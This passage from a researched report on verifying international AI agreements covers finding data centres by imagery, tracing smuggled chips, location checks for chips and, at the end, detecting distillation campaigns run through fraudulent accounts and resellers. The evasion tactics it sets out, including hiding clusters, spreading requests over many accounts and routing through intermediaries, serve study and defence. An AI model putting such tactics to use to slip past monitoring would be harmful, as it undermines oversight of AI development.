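4. They estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment or its chips, then its computing capacity and cost.

The team can find a data centre from a vague lead or by accident. The New York Times alerted the team to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, but the team knew only that some were in Madison County. In images of the county, they noticed a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres by accident while studying Meta's nearby Prometheus site in Ohio.

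Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling units** stand around the building or on its roof. They are usually rectangular, with fans on top.
- **Backup generators** form rows of rectangular units beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation** connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside a building.

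Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel is ten metres across, can show land clearing and new roofs. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimetres, and a recent one can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

Permits provide information that images cannot. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators. The permit lists how many there are and their capacity. Permits can also describe buildings that do not exist yet. But plans change, and many local governments do not put their permits online.

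To estimate power, Epoch AI uses this formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The capacity of each cooling unit comes from a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model's inputs are the type of equipment, the number and diameter of the fans, and the unit's floor area. The cooling overhead allows for the heat from power supplies and lighting that the cooling system must also remove.

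If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a data centre contains, it assumes the types the owner was probably installing at the time. For example, it assumes Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025. Its estimate of computing capacity can therefore be wrong even when the power figure is right.

### How accurate the estimates are

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test of the cooling model. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW of heat. A permit lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling:

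144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

The two figures for how much heat the towers can remove differ by less than 1%, but an accurate estimate of cooling capacity does not guarantee an equally accurate estimate of the computing equipment's power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts IT power at only 79 MW per building, or 237 MW for the three buildings in operation. Epoch AI normally assumes that a Google site's total power is 1.2 times its IT power. Cooling capacity should lie between the two, so 210.5 MW of cooling would imply at least 175 MW of IT power. Spare towers might explain the difference.

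The method also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, but the units were actually air-cooled condensers. The researchers noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was far too much for a building of that size. A smaller error of the same kind could easily go unnoticed.

Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The errors were smaller when Epoch AI compared the model's results with other figures, such as estimates based on the number of chips. The results were between 77% and 118% of those figures. However, Epoch AI had used the same figures to adjust the model, so new sites would be a stricter test.

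Several independent sources make an estimate more reliable. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, which gave figures between 139 and 190 MW for the total power of each building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as its estimate.

The cooling method does not work on some buildings. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get denser and produce more heat.

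### How much of the world's AI compute the database covers

Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* database listed 75 sites in early August 2026 and has since grown to 96. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

The database may include less than a third of all AI compute or almost four fifths of it. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much AI compute exists.

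Coverage also doesn't measure the chance of finding a particular site. Epoch AI concentrates on large data centres that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States. Much of the missing 54% is probably in smaller, older or foreign sites that it has not yet examined, and whose owners are not necessarily hiding them. Even complete coverage of publicly known sites would be little evidence that secret ones can be found.

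### Where images contradicted companies

Satellite images are better for checking known data centres than for finding new ones, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study of two known sites. Its author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch AI's methods.

One of the sites is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground there on a 100 MW data centre. An image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil, which supports the announcement.

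Khazna's next claim was more doubtful. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that the foundations were still unfinished. Images from May and June show further work on the foundations, and the metal frame seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something other than this frame by "steel structures". It had first expected the site to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in the April announcement it gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

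The other site is Colossus 1 in Memphis, which then belonged to xAI. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations there, 8 MW and 150 MW. Images showed a third substation about as large as the bigger one, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility later confirmed that xAI would receive this additional power. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

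In Memphis, local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. An image from October shows 12. The earlier photographs came from an aeroplane flight commissioned for that purpose, although the Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images could also have revealed the extra turbines.

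Images can also show that an announced site does not exist yet. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that, according to the data firm Sightline Climate, up to 11 GW of capacity due that year showed no signs of construction. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a Financial Times report, based on satellite data from the firm SynMax, that major American projects would miss their deadlines by more than three months. The companies deny that they are late.

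SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also tracks data centres, objects that figures like Sightline's mostly count speculative projects that were never likely to open in 2026. This is a good reason not to treat announcements as a forecast of capacity, but it is a weaker objection to SynMax's evidence if the late sites are already under construction.

### How detection depends on size

Smaller sites need less cooling and use more ordinary equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how this affects detection when nobody is hiding the site.

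| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Much larger buildings | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices | Difficult |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings | No distinctive exterior |

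A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual. A site that uses air-cooled chillers would have no towers to spot, but it would need a great many chillers for a building of its size.

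The main evidence for the 10 MW threshold is a test of a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings from images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in the test sample and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. No site in the sample was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test does not show where in that range the program starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this single analysis. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

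The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious about large sites. It focuses on data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that even these may look too generic for an analyst to spot without knowing where to look. The two views are partly compatible, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a large country.

The smallest clusters used for AI research cannot be found reliably. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger models, so researchers who want to advance the frontier still need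 bigger, more visible clusters to test them.

### The problem of false alarms

Secret AI data centres are presumably rare, and ordinary buildings are not. Even an accurate search can therefore produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country has 30,000 candidate buildings and ten of them are secret AI sites. A program finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

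false alarms = 29,990 × 1% ≈ 300

share of flagged buildings that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 300) ≈ 3%

Investigators would have to check 309 buildings to find nine sites, and would still miss one. Searching for smaller sites would produce more false alarms, because more buildings resemble them. With a million candidates, the same 1% error rate would produce about 10,000.

A second test that also finds 90% of real sites and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings would cut the 300 false alarms to three and keep eight of the nine real sites. Inspectors could easily visit those eleven buildings. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A hospital, for example, has chillers and uses a lot of electricity around the clock, so both tests might wrongly flag it.

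Finding a data centre also doesn't show that it runs AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. This matters more as developers lease smaller existing sites, because there may be no new construction to notice.

Public records can narrow the search. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a machine-learning model that ranks data centres by how closely their recorded infrastructure resembles that of known AI sites. Many operators of AI sites have never disclosed what the sites do, so the model treats a site with no evidence of AI use as unknown rather than ordinary. In tests on companies absent from its training data, the sites it selected were more likely than average to have evidence of AI use. The paper presents the model as a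 way to choose sites for closer study, not to decide whether a particular site runs AI.

### Heat and electricity

Ordinary images show whether a building looks finished but not whether its chips are running. Epoch AI inferred that the first building at Omaha was operating because its roof had been complete for six months and the equipment around it for five. Companies' own dates are not much clearer. Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site operational when it starts to draw power and others when the first computing clusters come online.

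*Thermal images*, which record heat instead of reflected sunlight, could help distinguish data centres from other buildings. Because its chips run and are cooled around the clock, a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range, while many other buildings warm and cool with the day. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to judge whether a site is operating.

Resolution has been the main limit on detecting a data centre's heat from space. Each pixel in a thermal image from the Landsat 8 satellite is 100 metres wide, so a small data centre would occupy less than one pixel. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful details of buildings to be visible at that scale, but it lists the approach as future research. Heat also does not reveal what a building is used for,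 so a factory that runs day and night may look much like a data centre.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre tends to use a lot of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 MW, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals can also have such a load. Cryptocurrency mines can too, and the US government has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. By one estimate, there are also between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and most may have nothing to do with frontier AI.

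A steady load of 100 kW is too common to identify an AI data centre. The United States has millions of medium-sized commercial customers, and those with refrigeration or telephone equipment can look the same in the records.

Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government is unlikely to get. Utility records contain little information about a site with its own power plant, such as Nscale's planned campus in West Virginia. But a large gas plant is visible in images and may appear in permit records.

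Electricity records are most useful when combined with images. A building that looks ordinary but uses as much power as a small town deserves a closer look, as does one with rows of chillers but little recorded electricity use.

### When someone hides a site

Deliberate concealment weakens all these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain. Chip sales records give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be missing (see the section on tracing chips).

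Sites in this range could complete a large training run within months. At 30% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about six and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would take about 20 days. The larger cluster could do as much computation as Grok 4's training is estimated to have used in a little over three months.

Even a data centre in an unusual location leaves evidence. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model on the seabed without other states noticing. Existing underwater data centres are small. The one Microsoft ran off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020 had 864 servers and used 240 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts, as much as 600 to 800 data centres of that size.

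The main obstacle at that scale would be maintenance, since power and cooling would be manageable. During 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, Meta's cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. On land, technicians can reseat a cable or replace a part, but to do the same in a sealed capsule on the seabed, they would have to bring it up. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but this would be expensive and involve long delays.

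Teague and colleagues also compared ways to detect such a site:

- **Thermal imaging** would rarely work once the site was running, because the sea usually disperses the heat before it can noticeably warm the surface.
- **Underwater microphones** might pick up the hum of its transformers from about 5 to 20 km away. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so investigators would need other evidence to identify the source.
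- **Optical and radar satellites** cannot see a submerged site but could observe its construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need. Few shipyards can build the capsules.

Ships would return to the site for repairs, giving satellites more chances to detect it. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underwater sites a less likely way to evade an agreement than sites on land. But detection depends on governments watching the ships and shipyards, and a site completed before they started watching could escape notice.

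### Inspections and people who talk

An inspector inside a building can see things that no image shows, such as whether the racks hold AI chips, but someone must first decide which building to inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats inspections for undeclared sites as a supplement to other methods. It treats satellite images the same way, because a determined state could evade both.

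Inspections of foreign sites are also politically difficult. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the other state has no right to refuse. No state has used this power, according to Scher. A similar right to inspect AI facilities might still deter violations, but the precedent suggests that governments would be reluctant to use it on weak evidence. A list with 300 false alarms would add to their reluctance.

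People who work on a secret project can provide much better evidence than the suspicious look of a building's roof. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three AI models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who build and maintain the data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also names hardware vendors and the technicians who install cooling as possible sources.

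A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person on a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, a project with 300 people would have a 95% chance of at least one report in that time, and a project with 30 people would have a 26% chance. If each person's chance were 0.1%, the larger project's chance would fall to 26%. The 1% and 0.1% figures are invented, and people on a secret project do not decide independently. Their employer may have chosen them for their loyalty, and they may all fear the same punishment.

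Governments can encourage whistleblowers by offering them money and protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes a similar programme for secret AI projects, with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. This needs little new technology, so a government could start it much sooner than it could develop a reliable way to search the world's buildings. It would work least well in countries where employees cannot safely contact anyone outside.

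Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and follow payments for chips or staff, so they do not have to wait for a whistleblower. There is a precedent in nuclear inspections, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. However, an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something, and other governments may not believe it without proof.

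All these human sources could become less useful as AI takes over more of the research, because a project with 30 researchers instead of 300 has fewer people who might talk. But someone must still install the chips and repair the cooling, and Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved in building and maintaining data centres even if AI can do all the engineering work on the models.

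## Can AI chips be traced to whoever holds them?

A handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, so researchers can look for hidden data centres by starting with those companies' sales. They estimate how many chips the companies have sold, subtract what known owners hold, and examine the rest. This method accounts for more than three quarters of the world's AI compute, but it estimates who bought the chips and doesn't show where they are now.

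### What the totals leave unexplained

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten did this subtraction with Epoch AI's ownership figures:

20.2 million produced − 15.7 million traced to named companies ≈ 4.5 million

Chinese companies as a group hold 1.12 million of the remainder, and "other" owners hold 3.36 million.

These units, which Koopmanschap and Barten call chips, are almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI puts the world total at about 20 million in that unit. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. A gap of a million H100-equivalents could therefore be only 400,000 recent chips.

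Epoch AI's estimates for seven companies (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX) add up to 15.7 million, so "other" covers everyone else outside mainland China. In this group, Epoch AI lists the smaller neoclouds, Tesla (which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents) and the national projects that brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Smuggled chips probably belong here too, because Epoch AI assumes that they were not diverted from the largest customers' purchases.

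Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could identify many of the remaining owners and would leave about a million units unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but the inputs are not accurate enough to make it a firm one. The 90% interval for Google's TPUs alone is 1.4 million wide. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in its treatment of Oracle's chips that had inflated the "other" category by around 1 million, as much as the limit itself.

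A single hidden cluster of that size is unlikely, since it would draw about a gigawatt, as much as the largest known sites. A hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each would also fit within the remainder and would be much harder to find. But most of the unlisted owners are probably small companies with no reason to publish their holdings, so the remainder is not evidence that hidden clusters of either kind exist.

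Customs records provide a separate check on ownership estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Chinese companies own just over 5% if smuggled chips are excluded, and about 9% if Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips is added. The 9% and 10% figures may cover different periods, so their closeness could be partly luck.

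### How many chips are smuggled to China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to estimate that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first starts with indictments and news reports, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. In simplified form:

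smuggled chips = alleged amount × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Nobody has measured the last term, the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%, partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. For illustration, if 60% of the alleged chips reached China, the formula gives about 210,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 680,000 at 25%, and 1.7 million at 10%. Epoch AI's full simulation, which treats each case separately, has a median of 530,000.

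The second calculation looks at the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal:

smuggled chips = number of dealers × chips sold per dealer ÷ share of smuggled chips that dealers handle

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It estimates that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. The median for both years is 700,000.

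Epoch AI averages the results of two calculations, so the combined range is narrower than the range from either one. Averaging reduces the uncertainty only if the errors in the two calculations are unrelated. Some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the true range may be wider.

Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower, one from CNAS for 2024 and one from the newsletter ChinaTalk, which extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

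| Estimate, in H100-equivalents (90% interval) | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Based on CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI also modelled its resale calculation on CNAS's work. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the data were patchy and likely unreliable.

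A dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which suggests that even the high estimates reflect many separate buyers rather than one large secret cluster. A few alleged diversions, however, were very large.

### How diversions come to light

The largest prosecution concerns employees of Supermicro, an American company that assembles servers. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to an intermediary company, which sent most of them on to China through brokers. Epoch AI puts the total at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. A single buyer with all of these chips could have performed 10²⁶ operations in two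 weeks at 30% of peak speed.

According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. BIS, the American export-control agency, had put shipments to the intermediary on hold long before the charges became public. Prosecutors also say the company could not store or use as many servers as it was ordering. A supplier or regulator could have noticed this by comparing its orders with the size of its data centres.

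The next largest suspected diversion emerged from that comparison. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but when Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

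Smaller cases are better proven. In a plea deal, a defendant in the Hao Global case accepted that 1,776 H100s were believed to have reached China. A November 2025 indictment accused three Chinese nationals of sending chips through Thailand and Malaysia. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport because the shipment was falsely labelled as computer components, according to an automated summary in the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

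Researchers can also find diverted chips in public records. C4ADS searched Chinese procurement documents and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments in trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These amounts are tiny compared with those in the Supermicro allegations, but C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents.

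Comparing two countries' trade statistics can reveal much larger flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such a gap can show that goods are missing from one country's records, but not who sent or bought them.

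In most of these cases, the evidence appeared after the chips had moved. Catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments, so investigators may eventually learn about many chips they were too late to stop.

### How location verification works

*Location verification* would test where a chip is after its delivery. The usual proposal has five steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and keeps a matching public key. The public key can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
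2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.
5. It converts the delay into a maximum distance, since no signal can travel faster than light.

The conversion is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

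Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km per second, because part of the route might be a radio link. The limit then becomes 1,500 km. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, since cables take detours and equipment along the way takes time to respond.

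A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. The test is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply arrived in well under 2 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could use up much of that time. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, because each reply time sets a maximum distance from that server and the chip must be within all of those distances.

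Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. This makes the test more reliable than looking up an internet address, which may not match the equipment's real location. But a poor connection can make a chip fail the test even when it is where it should be.

The test proves only that something holding the secret key answered from within the circle. If someone extracted the key, a different device could answer. The method therefore needs chips that protect the key even from the chip's owner, software that only the manufacturer can change, and secure servers.

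A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage, or on a private network with no outside connection. Someone would have to follow up, probably in person.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. The test result for a server in Malaysia would not change if a Chinese company rented it, so customer checks would still be necessary.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's position

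The United States has no law requiring such checks, but Congress is close to passing one. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

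The act might not require the kind of location verification described above. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. Periodic audits at the customer's site or an exchange of signals could satisfy that requirement, and the department would have up to a year after the act becomes law to choose a mechanism. Eastland's sources said the bills attached to the defence package had changed little, so the final text is probably similar.

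Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that a year is too long and that inspections should be random or at very short notice. Limiting notice is particularly important because an operator that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it.

Nvidia's trade association opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who discussed the technical details with Nvidia staff, says they told him the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats this account from MIT Technology Review, which noted that it went further than anything Nvidia had made public. Nvidia put nothing in writing for Foster and did not respond to requests for comment. His account is reasonable evidence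 that Nvidia's engineers consider location checks possible, but it doesn't show that the company has tested them at scale or would switch them on for every customer.

### Registries, resale reports and inspections

Location verification needs a list of chips to check. A *registry* would record each chip when it leaves the factory and update the entry when it reaches a data centre or changes hands. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most include a registry. They argue that tracking new chips remains practical even when the rules cover small clusters.

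| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Who should hold each chip, and where | Its entries may be false or out of date |
| Resale reporting | When a chip gets a new owner | It depends on the seller's honesty |
| Location verification | That the chip's key is within a certain distance | Silence is ambiguous, and older chips may lack the security it needs |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in the building | It is slow and needs access |

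No country has a complete registry of AI chips, but some governments and companies are building parts of one. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. Nvidia already inspects some deliveries. One Chinese broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff.

If the registry were reliable, inspectors could pick entries at random and ask to see those chips instead of counting every chip. The chance of finding at least one missing chip follows the same formula as the chance of a whistleblower's report, with the missing share of chips in place of *p*.

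At Megaspeed, about 37% of the imported chips were missing from Nvidia's inventory. Ten random checks would have had a 99% chance of revealing a problem. If only 1% were missing, inspectors would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance. These figures assume that inspectors can tell one chip from another. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House of Representatives committee describes how smugglers have copied serial numbers to deceive inspectors who announced their visits. A signed reply from each chip would be much harder to fake than a printed label, so inspections and location verification work better together than separately.

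Resale reporting is the weakest of the four methods when used alone, because a smuggler has no reason to report a sale. Rewarding other people for reporting smuggling could help. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information. BIS would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days. The Senate has passed the bill, but the House must also approve it.

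### Objections to tracking chips

A data-centre operator may not want a manufacturer, or the American government, to know where its chips are and when they are running. The delay test reveals only a chip's maximum distance from the server, and a third party could run the servers and report only whether each chip passed. However, a registry would have to contain real addresses, and foreign governments might object to an American agency holding a list of their military or intelligence sites.

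Software that answers messages from outside can create new security holes for attackers to exploit. Customers may also suspect that a manufacturer able to locate a chip could disable it. A chip can sign a random number without a remote off switch, and independent experts could inspect the software to confirm that it does nothing else. Inspection would reduce the risk but could not rule out an undiscovered flaw, which might then exist in millions of chips.

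Sellers of tracked chips could lose buyers who dislike tracking to Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers could serve few of these buyers at present. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The risk of lost sales will increase if Huawei's output grows faster than expected. It is also greater with customers who need only a few thousand chips than with those building a gigawatt campus.

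**Chips already sold.** A requirement imposed at export does not cover chips that are already abroad and stay with the same owner. Manufacturers may be able to add location checks to some of these chips with a software update, but only if the hardware can keep a cryptographic key secret. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that equipment outside the chip might monitor those that can't be updated this way, though whether this would work in every case is an open question.

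Chips sold before a rule takes effect will matter less over time. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that pace continued, after one year the older chips would make up 40% of all the computing power ever sold, and after two years 16%. They could still run existing models for as long as they worked, including the 660,000 H100-equivalents that may already be in China.

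## Can the copying, theft or use of a model be detected?

AI developers have caught several large campaigns to copy their models through fraudulent customer accounts. They have published their conclusions but little of the underlying data. Copying can also leave signs in the resulting model, and an attack may reveal that someone has a capable model. Private use of stolen weights is much harder to detect.

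### How distillation shows up in account records

A single request from a distiller usually looks harmless, because paying customers also ask for working code or help solving a problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks its model, Claude, to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

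CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sorts the signs into four groups:

- what the prompts ask for, such as written-out reasoning or marks for another model's answers
- who the customer claims to be, including email addresses, payment cards and the age of the account
- where the requests come from, and whether that fits the registered address
- how the customer behaves over time, such as repeating templates or switching to a new model as soon as it comes out

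Links between accounts are more useful for detecting copying than the volume from any one account. In June 2026 Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million *exchanges* (a request and its answer) between 22 April and 5 June, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, so a limit on each account would not have caught them.

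A developer also sees only part of the traffic. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or answers with the developer. Other customers use routing services that send each request to one of several companies' models, so the developer sees the routing service's credentials instead of the customer's, and only a fraction of the customer's requests. Resellers known as *transfer stations* mix distillation requests with ordinary ones from many customers. As CNAS points out, none of these intermediaries can hide the prompt itself from whoever runs the model.

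OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about copying attempts in April 2026. CNAS wants them to also exchange *hashes*, short codes computed from suspicious prompts, so that companies can spot the same campaign without showing one another their customers' text. An ordinary hash changes completely if one word changes, so to match prompts that vary a template slightly, companies would need a code that stays similar when the text does. CNAS reports that American competition and privacy law makes companies hesitant to share such data.

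### The allegations of 2026

In a letter to a US House committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter as describing a shift from collecting a model's reasoning to generating, cleaning and ranking training data in several stages. Google has documented a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning, but CNAS notes that Google did not explicitly identify the actor.

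On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic said it had connected the accounts through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and synchronized timing. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

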